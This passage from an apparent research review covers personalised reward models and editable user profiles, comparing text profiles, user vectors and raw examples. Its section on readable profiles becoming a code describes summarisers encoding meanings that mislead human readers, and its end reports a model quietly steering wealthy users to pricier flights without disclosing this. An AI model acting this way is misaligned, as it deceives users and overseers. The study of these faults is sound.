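3. The same model groups the reasons into about 50 themes and condenses these into 10 or 15 dimensions. Each has a name and a description of its low and high ends. For moral dilemmas, one dimension is privacy, which runs from "Public" to "Private".
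4. For each dimension, the model compares options two at a time and decides which is higher, with about 30 comparisons per option. It makes each comparison twice with the order reversed, and the method drops inconsistent answers. A Bradley–Terry model converts the rest into a score for every option.
5. A regression finds a direction in the embedding that reproduces these scores. For dimension k, it looks for a list of numbers v_k such that v_k · φ(A) is close to A's score on k.

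The last stage connects words to numbers. To find out how much more private one action is than another, the system multiplies the difference between their embeddings by the direction for privacy:

u_k = v_k · (φ(A) − φ(B))

The probability that a person prefers A is then σ(Σ θ_k u_k), where θ_k is the person's weight for dimension k. Gaebler and colleagues used the same weighted sum for principles, but here the scores come from the embedding, so no judge has to read each new option. Each person also needs only 10 weights instead of 4,096.

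In the second stage, a language model generates the reasons without access to anyone's choices, whereas Findeis and colleagues asked for rules that would explain particular choices. The dimensions are therefore the same for everyone and, like AlignX's fixed list, leave out some preferences. For example, none of the ten film dimensions covers music.

### How a correction enters the estimate

After each choice, the system shows three statements about the person, on the dimensions where the two options differ most. Someone who has picked a violent film might read that they "love" action intensity. One version of the interface lets the person affirm or remove each statement, and the other lets them move it to any of five levels, which for films are "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" and "love".

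Each level has a number on each dimension, taken from how widely pairs of options in the domain differ on it. "Indifferent" is always 0, and removing a statement also counts as 0. Someone who dislikes action but put up with it for the jokes can therefore express this only with the five levels. The system averages a person's answers on each dimension to get a list of values, θ̄, and uses it as a prior, a starting estimate that the choices can then shift. The final weights minimise

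−Σ log σ(θ · u) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is the usual loss on the person's choices, where each u is the chosen option minus the rejected one. The second keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards what the person has stated, with strength μ.

In an invented example, a viewer chooses a film that is one unit funnier than the alternative and has one unit more action. Humour and action explain the choice equally well, so with λ = 0.1 and no correction, the fit gives both a weight of 1.06. The screen shows two suggested statements, "likes humour" and "likes action". The viewer leaves the first alone and changes the second to "indifferent".

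The prior is now positive for humour and 0 for action. The system rescales it to the same overall length as the weights from the choice alone, which is √(1.06² + 1.06²) = 1.5. So θ̄ is 1.5 for humour and 0 for action. Refitting gives these results, where the last column is for a new pair in which one film is a unit funnier and the other has a unit more action:

| Estimate | Humour weight | Action weight | Original choice | Funnier film in new pair |
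|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice alone | 1.06 | 1.06 | 89% | 50% |
| With correction, μ = 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.61 | 88% | 68% |
| With correction, μ = 1 | 1.51 | 0.15 | 84% | 80% |

All three sets of weights explain the original choice about equally well, so that choice can't be used to distinguish between them. For the new pair, the correction changes the prediction from 50% to 80%.

If the viewer keeps picking action films after saying they're indifferent to them, the first term pushes the action weight back up, so the statement doesn't overrule the choices. *CLEAR* (2026), a recommender with an editable profile, instead gives explicit edits priority over what the system has inferred.

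### Two experiments with 20 choices each

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses in advance. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people picked which of two films they would rather watch right now. Everyone made 20 choices. A third only chose, a third could also affirm or remove statements, and a third could set the five levels.

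To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted the weights to 19 of a person's choices, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for all 20. For people who only made choices, predictions using the ten named dimensions were more accurate than those using ten random directions in the embedding, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films, or about one and a half more correct predictions out of 20.

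Random directions are easy to beat because few of them relate to why people like films. Principal component analysis is a harder comparison. This standard method finds the ten directions along which the options vary most but does not name them. The named dimensions did better than this method on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here.

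People's corrections brought further gains, but these were less consistent. The table also shows, on a six-point scale, how strongly participants preferred a profile that used their corrections to one based on their choices alone. Positive numbers mean they preferred the corrected profile.

| Type of correction | Accuracy gain, μ tuned afterwards | Accuracy gain, μ used live | Preference for corrected profile |
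|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 |

For the first column, the researchers chose μ and the other settings using some participants and measured the gain on the rest. All the gains were statistically significant except the one for affirming or removing statements about films, which made no real difference. The second column uses the settings from the experiment, which had a stronger pull towards people's statements, and only its 1.8-point gain was significant. A developer who gives people's corrections too much weight can therefore lose most of the corrections' benefit. The best setting differed between the two domains, and Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people before using the method in a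 new domain.

The advantage from corrections shrank as the model saw more choices, so corrections would be most useful for new users. But real people's corrections helped less than they could have. The researchers also simulated participants who knew their own preferences but made a mistake on one statement in ten. With the live settings, these simulated participants gained 3.7 points from affirming or removing statements about dilemmas and 5.7 points from the five levels. Real participants gained 1.8 and 1.1 points, respectively.

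### What it means when people approve of a profile

People preferred the corrected profile in all four groups, including the one where corrections did not improve accuracy. The gap between preference and accuracy is wider in the live column, which covers the settings that produced the profiles participants judged. On films, neither kind of correction reliably improved the predictions, yet the preference for corrected profiles was about twice as strong as on dilemmas. Participants also rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate.

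Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that tastes in films are easier to put into words. It may also matter that participants had just approved the statements behind the profile. Someone who has agreed several times that they love suspense will recognise themselves in a profile that puts suspense near the top, whether or not they choose films for it.

There is direct evidence that people will endorse a wrong account of their preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot responses. On a fifth of the trials, they next saw the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain their choice. Participants didn't notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant who had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer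 as a planet.

Those were unfamiliar texts that nobody had strong feelings about, and participants couldn't see the two responses side by side. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people caught between a third and half of the changes researchers made to their answers on moral and political questions. Reviewing a profile of one's own tastes is probably closer to those earlier experiments. Even so, a user's approval is weak evidence that a profile is accurate, and a developer has to test the profile on choices the user made separately.

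Low accuracy doesn't prove the approved profile wrong, either. Accuracy measures how well a profile predicts what people pick, and the owner of the smart pantry would want a profile that predicts their snacking less well. A viewer who asks for fewer action films and then picks one may have described themselves badly or given in to temptation. We can't tell which from their choices or their approval of the profile, so the designers of a system that accepts edits have to decide whether it should predict people's choices or follow their stated wishes.

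### Little coverage of chatbot responses

Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, including conciseness, structure, depth and formality. These captured only 6.2% of the variation between the responses' embeddings, compared with 15% to 17% in the other domains. The best possible 15 directions would have captured about seven times as much. The dimensions also overlapped more. "Actionability" and "Practicality" are hard to tell apart, as are "Conciseness" and "Efficiency", so a user who changes one might not know whether to change the other.

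The 6.2% is the share of variation between randomly paired responses that the dimensions capture, not the share of people's preferences. Much of that variation may come from differences in subject that don't affect which response someone likes. On films, dimensions that captured under 15% of the variation were enough to improve predictions. But the researchers ran no experiment with people on chatbot responses, so it's unknown whether corrections would help a reward model in the setting where developers most often use one.

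### Working out a profile in conversation

Correcting statements works only if people are shown statements about things they care about. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, let people name their own criteria in response to a language model's questions. They reported the same two studies, with the same 30 participants, in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025).

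In the larger study, 21 people defined what it means for a software agent to be respectful. The agent moves around a grid of four orchards, each belonging to a different agent, and picks apples. The procedure had four steps:

1. The system sorted over 1,000 recordings of the agent into groups of similar behaviour and showed the participant a typical one from each group. The participant explained in one to three sentences whether the agent was being respectful.
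2. A language model guessed which features the participant was using, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggested others to consider, such as whether the agent picks up rubbish or takes its neighbours' apples.
3. The participant responded to the guess and the suggestions, and could go back and explain the recordings again.
4. The system looked for the recording it was least sure about and asked the participant to explain that one too.

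The system's uncertainty is 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|. If the model gives the two labels probabilities of 55% and 45%, the uncertainty is 0.9. If it gives them 99% and 1%, the uncertainty is 0.02, so there is little point in asking.

The reward model is a language model that reads the whole conversation and then labels new recordings. So the profile is a transcript, which keeps the participant's own words and examples but is harder to check and edit than a short list.

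The other nine participants did the same for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should put at risk. Everyone then labelled 50 new cases. The researchers tested the dialogue-based model on 20 of these and compared it with a language model given the participant's explanations but not the reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on the other 30 cases, using either one person's labels or everyone's.

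| Reward model | Respectful agent | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for the respectful agent weight both labels equally, so guessing would give 50%. The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, although it had 21 times as much data as an individual's network. People's ideas of respect were evidently too different to pool. The researchers found 12 features in the conversations. One participant used a single feature, three used seven, and only one pair of participants used the same set. Many combined features with conditions, which a sentence can express but a fixed weight can't. For some, entering another agent's orchard was acceptable if that agent had done it first.

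On the self-driving car, where participants agreed more, both networks in the table beat the dialogue, though their task was easier because they received a ready-made list of facts about each case. Blair and colleagues emphasise that the dialogue needs only a handful of examples, but the conversations took 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. Participants labelled all 50 cases in 14 and 12 minutes respectively. For the car, about seven minutes of labelling would therefore have produced a better model than 18 minutes of conversation. The dialogue might do better now, because the language models used were several generations behind today's.

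The dialogue improved on explanations alone by 9 points in the first study and 12 in the second. The second study had only nine people, so its gain could be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. Blair and colleagues attribute the gains to reflection. Another possible reason is that the dialogue gave the model more text about each person. Comparing the dialogue with equally long explanations that people wrote without prompting would help separate the two.

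Several participants also reported that the suggestions changed their idea of respect by raising features they hadn't thought of. The researchers intended this, because they believe that people form preferences about unfamiliar situations by thinking them through. But participants labelled the test cases after the conversation. If the system had persuaded someone that picking up rubbish is a sign of respect, the reward model got credit for predicting a view that the system had helped to create. Having participants also label some cases before the conversation would show how much their views had changed.

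A profile built from people's explanations can't include reasons they don't have. One participant decided three or four of the hardest car dilemmas on "first instinct" or "vibes".

### Consent and privacy

Chatbots such as ChatGPT write profiles of their users, usually without being asked. These profiles consist of "memories", short notes that shape later responses. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from 80 users who had obtained their data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, and donated it. In 96% of cases, the user's message contained no request to remember anything. About 28% of the memories included personal data as the law defines it, and about 52% included psychological details, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. These two shares are approximate because a language model sorted the memories, and it agreed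 with human annotators 74% of the time.

Because the notes are in plain language, the people they describe can object to them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. The participants rated 215 inferences and judged 77% accurate. They were more curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

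Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that were wrong, including one that treated a single request as a habit. ("I only asked you one time," the participant objected.) An edit can fix those. They were also uncomfortable with 15 accurate inferences, on subjects such as gender identity and unpublished research, and wanted to limit who could use them. On a five-point scale, average comfort was 3.75 when the chatbot's provider used an inference, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that act on the user's behalf. A profile editor that only lets people change the text therefore lacks a control that many of them want. The study had few participants, and most used chatbots daily, so other people may be less comfortable with the provider using inferences.

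People can correct only what they can see. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026, using invented people with unusual personal details. On average, the memories that users could view contained about 20% less information than the assistants had stored. Even a user who carefully corrects the visible profile may therefore leave a mistake in the stored information they can't see.

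Readable text is also easy for others to exploit. When Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email, it disclosed to an outside recipient 31.9% of the stored details they tested for. Responses can also reveal what is in a profile without repeating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that an observer can sometimes tell from a response whether a particular memory was in the model's input, even if the response never mentions the subject. *DP-MemView* (2026) reports that giving the model only the memories relevant to a task, or filtering its responses, did not stop protected details from influencing what it wrote. This follows from controllability, because a profile that changes the responses also leaves traces in them.

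Deleting a sensitive line from a text profile should be simple, whereas removing a fact from a model's weights may require retraining. But all five assistants that Jarin and colleagues tested still disclosed some personal details after a complete deletion, including some about health and self-harm.

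## How text compares with vectors and raw examples

The case for written profiles is weaker if they predict people's choices less accurately than user vectors or raw examples do. It also depends on whether the model follows what the profile says, since otherwise correcting the profile achieves nothing.

### New users

Researchers have compared text with numbers for longer in recommender systems than in any other field. The standard numeric method, collaborative filtering, predicts a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. In a common version, matrix factorisation, the system learns one list of numbers for each user and another for each item, and combines them to predict a rating. If a user has rated only three films, the system can't learn that user's numbers well. A sentence such as "likes slow, quiet films" is then more useful, because a language model can already identify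 which films are slow and quiet.

*Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) reports that language models given only written preferences could compete with collaborative filtering when there was almost no data on what a person had watched. In *Language-Based User Profiles for Recommendation* (2024), Dai, Zhou and Joachims had one language model summarise a person's film ratings and another make predictions from the summary. For people who had rated few films, this could be more accurate than matrix factorisation. It often worked as well as, or better than, giving the second model the ratings themselves.

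*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compares three forms of data: a table of which users had interacted with which items, free-text profiles, and named features that a language model extracted from the profiles. Text clearly beat collaborative filtering on the interaction table for new users and remained competitive as their histories grew. The named features kept most of the text's predictive value. Combining all three forms gave the most accurate predictions, so each evidently contained information the others lacked.

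Text profiles face stronger numeric baselines in reward modelling than in recommendation, because the baselines for reward models use the content of the responses. Collaborative filtering methods such as matrix factorisation need many people to have rated the same items, but a chatbot writes a new response each time.

### A change of subject

Text also has an advantage on subjects a system wasn't trained on. Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, trained a small summariser to write profiles from people's clothing purchases. A separate model converted each profile and product into a list of numbers. The summariser earned more reward the closer a profile's numbers were to those of the person's next purchase, relative to other products.

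In the test, a ranking model orders 100 items, one of which the person went on to choose. The table shows how often that item came in the top ten. All the ranking models had trained only on clothing:

| Information about the user | Clothing | Books | Electronics | Sports | Google reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases as vectors (SASRec) | 52.6% | 37.1% | 28.7% | 38.4% | 34.0% |
| Last 10 purchases as text | 36.6% | 46.5% | 29.8% | 41.3% | 44.6% |
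| Last 10 purchases and a profile | 40.6% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 42.4% | 48.4% |

The numeric model was 12 points ahead on clothing but behind on everything else. On books, sports and Google reviews, most of the text's advantage came from writing out the last ten purchases, and the profile added only one to four points. When the ranking models could train on the subject they were tested on, the numeric ones did better. The best of them put the right item in the top ten 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 52.4% for the model with profiles. The two were about equally good at placing it near the very top.

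Tan and colleagues also had a larger language model, Gemma 3 12B, predict a user's next star rating from either a profile or the user's full history. Its predictions were off by 0.8 to 1.1 stars on average with the full history and by 1.5 to 1.8 with a profile. A likely reason is that a profile describes what someone buys but not how freely they give five stars, which the past ratings show directly.

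The results were closer for predicting the next purchase. The profile did almost as well as the full history for clothing and books, worse for electronics and sports, and better for Google reviews, where histories were longest. The best input on all five datasets was a profile together with the last ten purchases, so a system that has room for the extra text has little reason to leave out the recent examples.

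### Two numbers per person

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, developed a strong numeric alternative called Meta Reward Modeling. It scores each response with two functions that all users share, and combines the results using two personal weights:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂

Every user starts with the same weights, which the method then adjusts using a few of that user's choices. Suppose both weights start at 0.5, and response A scores one point higher than B on φ₁ but one point lower on φ₂. The model predicts a 50% chance that the user prefers A. If the user does prefer A, one update with a step size of 0.4 changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.3. For another pair with the same score differences, A's weighted total would now be 0.4 points higher than B's, and the model would predict a 60% chance that the user prefers A.

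The method learns starting weights that work well after such an update. For each training user, it adjusts the weights using some of the user's choices and tests them on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the shared functions to reduce the test error, counting users with large errors more heavily.

These are the results for people who weren't in the training data. The Reddit task is to choose between two summaries of a post:

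| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| User vector (Variational Preference Learning) | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| Written persona | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% |

The written personas use the method of Ryan and colleagues. Meta Reward Modeling beat the personas by 0.4 points on PRISM and 1.0 on Reddit, and beat the shared model by 0.7 and 1.2. A newer base reward model raised Meta Reward Modeling's accuracy to 65.2% on PRISM and 69.6% on Reddit, but the other methods didn't get that upgrade. All these gains are small. The learned starting point was essential, since fitting each person's weights without it gave 63.1% accuracy on PRISM, which is worse than ignoring the person.

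The methods differ more in compute than in accuracy. Once the shared model is trained, Meta Reward Modeling stores two numbers per person and finds them in a single quick update. Writing a persona takes repeated calls to a language model, which was so slow that Cai and colleagues tested the personas on only a quarter of each user's test pairs.

That shortcut weakens another of their findings, that written personas did worst for the 10% of users who were hardest to predict. With fewer test pairs per user, more users get very low scores by chance. PRISM users have only about six conversations each, so this effect could be large.

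The two numbers, though, have no labels, like the entries of a user vector, so even a vague text profile is more useful to the person it describes.

### When the reasons are already in words

PRISM records what people chose but not exactly why. In *Personalized RewardBench*, each of the 2,830 questions comes with written criteria for satisfying the person who asked it, such as covering how to communicate with a supervisor. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that meets the criteria and another that avoids them. Human raters gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria and the second kind about 1.5.

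Without any information about the user, the best model picked the right response 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. This is well above chance partly because many of the criteria are things most people want. The preferred responses were also somewhat better in general. For example, in questions about society and culture, they averaged 4.97 for helpfulness, compared with 4.30 for the others. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose to between 98% and 99% when it had the criteria.

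Describing a person's preferences accurately from their history is difficult. Because standard reward models are less accurate when their input includes the raw history, the researchers trained a language model to read the history and the current question and list the criteria the person probably had in mind. Given this list, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no information about the user.

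General summaries of each person were less reliable. The researchers added them to five kinds of trained reward model, testing each on three subjects. Accuracy rose in 12 of 15 comparisons for models with eight billion parameters, but in only five of 15 for models with three billion. For some methods, the version without a summary already had other information about the user, so those comparisons measure only what the summary added to it. For one method whose version without a summary had no such information, adding the summary had effects ranging from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 4.7.

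The choice of base model affected accuracy more than the summary did. An ordinary reward model built on the smaller base was 10 to 14 points more accurate than one built on the larger base.

### Preferences that people can't put into words

Scores with the correct criteria are near-perfect partly because the benchmark was built so that written criteria separate the two responses. Real preferences may include things nobody can state. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much written criteria miss, using 2.8 million texts and real outcomes such as prizes, votes and editors' decisions. It compared a model given only a text's scores on written criteria and automatic checks with one that could also learn from the text itself.

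The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement.

One objection is that the researchers might simply have missed some good criteria. They estimated the value of the missing ones from how often their search still found something new:

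value still missing ≤ G · μ / (1 − μ) + an allowance for rare, valuable criteria

G is the improvement from the last round of searching, and μ is the probability that the next criterion is new. If the last round improved predictions by one point and 20% of its proposals were new, the first term is 1 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 points. The gaps remained after this correction.

Spangher and colleagues measured preferences that many people share and treated individual taste as noise. Their results therefore don't show whether one person's reasons are easier or harder to put into words than a whole field's.

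### Storing numbers and writing words

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiPersona*, combine the two forms. Their method keeps a person's stable preferences as numbers and writes out what those preferences imply for the current conversation:

1. A language model reads the person's past choices and produces lists of numbers that represent likely reasons for them.
2. The method replaces each list with the nearest entry in a codebook, a limited set of lists that all users share.
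3. A language model reads the person's codebook entries and the current conversation, then describes what this person probably wants here.
4. Another language model reads the description and picks the response that fits it better.

The codebook is meant to remove details specific to one conversation, so that someone who likes direct answers about work can share an entry with someone who likes them about shopping.

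On PRISM users who weren't in the training data, the final model's accuracy was 56.3% without any information about the person, 57.5% with the best of the written personas and 59.4% with EpiPersona. With a different final model, the figures were 55.9%, 58.4% and 59.2%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. Replacing EpiPersona's codebook entries with a text summary of the person gave an accuracy of about 57%, so the entries seem to have kept a little information that the text lost.

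EpiPersona's advantage was greatest when the new conversation was unlike the person's earlier ones. Its accuracy was 4 points lower in unfamiliar conversations than in familiar ones, while two methods using text personas dropped by 14 and 18 points. EpiPersona led by about 5 points in unfamiliar conversations, which implies that at least one of the text methods was ahead in familiar ones. It also did especially well for people with few recorded choices.

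A second version of EpiPersona outputs a score without writing a description. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it reached 58.5% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 58.2% for Variational Preference Learning and 57.1% for both Meta Reward Modeling and a shared model. Meta Reward Modeling had a small lead in its developers' own tests, but not here. Its accuracy was also much higher in those tests, perhaps because they started from a model that could already score responses. With differences this small, the ranking of methods depends heavily on the set-up.

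Users get only part of the benefit of text. They can read the description for the current conversation and object to it, but the codebook entries behind it are as opaque as any user vector. Correcting the description doesn't change those entries, so the same mistake can return in the next conversation.

### How a readable profile could become a code

A profile written entirely in ordinary sentences can still mislead readers. Suppose a summariser and a reward model train together on data from people who like either long or short answers. The summariser could write "values honesty" for everyone who likes long answers and "values kindness" for everyone else. The reward model would learn to score long answers higher when the profile contains "honesty". Its predictions could be perfect, but anyone reading the profiles would be misinformed about what these users value.

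The training loss can't detect this. Let c be a rule that replaces every profile z with a different text, c(z), without ever using the same replacement twice. If a new reward model, r′, treats each replacement as the old one treated the original, then

r′(A | c(z)) − r′(B | c(z)) = r(A | z) − r(B | z)

for every pair, and the loss stays the same. Prediction alone therefore gives the models no reason to use words in their ordinary sense. In practice, both usually start as language models that already know what "short" means, so plain wording is likely to earn rewards first.

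Training allows a summariser to end up this way but doesn't force it to. Milder problems have occurred. LinkedIn's summariser once described a member's relevance score as "extremely high", and POPI's summaries became nearly useless to an untuned generator after repeated rounds of joint training.

Freezing the summariser, as Sorensen and colleagues did, rules out an invented code but also keeps the summariser from learning which details matter.

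A penalty for drifting from the original language model, like POPI's, still allows some learning. Suppose the original model, after reading someone's choices, would write an accurate phrase 20% of the time and a misleading one 2% of the time. Before weighting, the penalty is log(1/0.2) = 1.6 for always writing the accurate phrase and log(1/0.02) = 3.9 for always writing the misleading one. With a weight of 0.01, the difference is only about 0.02. A profile that takes the reward model from 50% to near certainty adds 0.69 to the reward, so such a weak penalty would hardly discourage using the misleading phrase as a code. A much stronger penalty can make the summaries generic. PLUS gave up some of its protection against codes by greatly reducing its penalty for PRISM.

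Tan and colleagues added a second reward to encourage profiles that work as text. After writing a profile, the summariser has to use it to pick the person's next purchase from several options. This discourages profiles that affect only the numerical ranking. However, the summariser both writes the profile and answers the question, so it could still learn to use words in ways that only it can interpret.

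Giving the profile to a model that took no part in the training is a better check, because a code that only two models shared would not help another model. Gemma 3 12B predicted the next clothing purchase correctly 43.2% of the time with these profiles, compared with 32.7% with profiles from the untrained summariser. POPI's summaries also helped several other models.

Language models might still share associations that people don't have, such as taking "appreciates nuance" to mean that someone wants a long answer. Only a test with human readers can rule this out.

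### Changing the words and measuring the effect

A more direct test of faithfulness is to edit one sentence and see what happens to the scores. Take the earlier profile, "Prefers short answers. Wants a source for every factual claim. Dislikes jokes." We can score two pairs of responses, one in which only the second response contains a joke and one in which the responses differ only in length. A faithful model should react like this:

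| Edit to "Dislikes jokes" | Pair that differs in jokes | Pair that differs in length |
|---|---|---|
| Reword it as "Doesn't enjoy humour" | No change | No change |
| Delete it | The response without a joke loses most of its lead | No change |
| Change it to "Likes jokes" | The response with a joke takes the lead | No change |

The quantity to measure is the change in the score difference:

Δ = [r(A | new profile) − r(B | new profile)] − [r(A | old profile) − r(B | old profile)]

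Suppose the response without a joke leads by 1.2 points under the original profile, so it has a 77% chance of being preferred. If reversing the sentence puts it 1.0 point behind, Δ is −2.2 and its chance falls to 27%. If the short response also drops by a point relative to the long one, the model has been using "jokes" as a sign of something else.

Reversing a sentence's meaning can reveal a mistake that rewording it would not. A model that only matches topics might raise the score of every joke whenever a profile mentions jokes, even if the user dislikes them. Deleting a sentence also shortens the profile, which may affect the scores by itself. The test should therefore include deleting a sentence that is irrelevant to the pair.

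Most of the comparisons above measured accuracy and didn't include edits like these. The matching test by Sorensen and colleagues came close, but it used whole profiles chosen for their large effect. Wang and colleagues swapped labels in raw examples rather than words in a profile.

In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) tested how editing a profile changes the star ratings that a recommender predicts from it. They changed a profile of someone who likes romantic comedies to describe a fan of crime and mystery thrillers, then compared the predicted ratings of 330 films, split equally among romance, action and crime.

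The edit raised the predicted ratings of all three groups. Crime films gained 0.09 stars and romances 0.06, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of crime films in the top 50 rose only from 28% to 30%. A user who made this edit would see the predicted ratings change but get almost the same recommendations.

To explain this, we can split each predicted rating into three parts:

rating = a(profile) + b(film) + c(profile, film)

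The first part is how generously this person rates everything, and the second is how highly people rate this film. Only the third part can represent one person liking crime films more than another does. It accounted for 16% of the variation in predicted ratings, while the profile alone accounted for 48%. Mamie and van den Bergh attribute this to the training data, which contained only films that people had chosen to watch and review. Without examples of mismatches between people and films, the recommender could do well by learning who rates generously and which films their viewers rate highly.

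They also altered the model's internal activity directly. A simple classifier reading that activity had put the chance that the user preferred crime films at 6%. The change raised it to nearly 100%, but the rankings barely moved. A model can therefore represent a preference without using it in its rankings.

This was hard to see from the recommender's accuracy. Its average error on films was 0.687 stars, compared with 0.686 for matrix factorisation, and using raw reviews instead of profiles made little difference. But in the ranking test, the recommender only reordered films that each person had already chosen. Mamie and van den Bergh then mixed one film the person had chosen with 99 they hadn't. On average, the recommender ranked the chosen film above only 51% to 54% of the others, where chance is 50%. Ranking films by popularity gave 70%, and a version of matrix factorisation trained to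 rank films gave 81%.

Reward models trained on preference pairs are less prone to this fault. When the model subtracts one response's score from the other's, a(profile) cancels, so learning how generous a person is doesn't reduce the loss. The model can still ignore the profile and rely on b alone, which the same editing test would reveal.

Changing the user while keeping the request fixed can show whether a model puts its assumptions about the user above the request. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses this test on AI agents that recommend flights. When wealthy and low-income users both asked for the cheapest option, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that cost an average of $336 for wealthy users and $128 for low-income users. Models rarely disclosed that they had weighed anything besides price.

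Stating a maximum price in numbers nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A profile with the line "spends at most $200 on a flight" may therefore have more effect than one with "prefers cheap flights".
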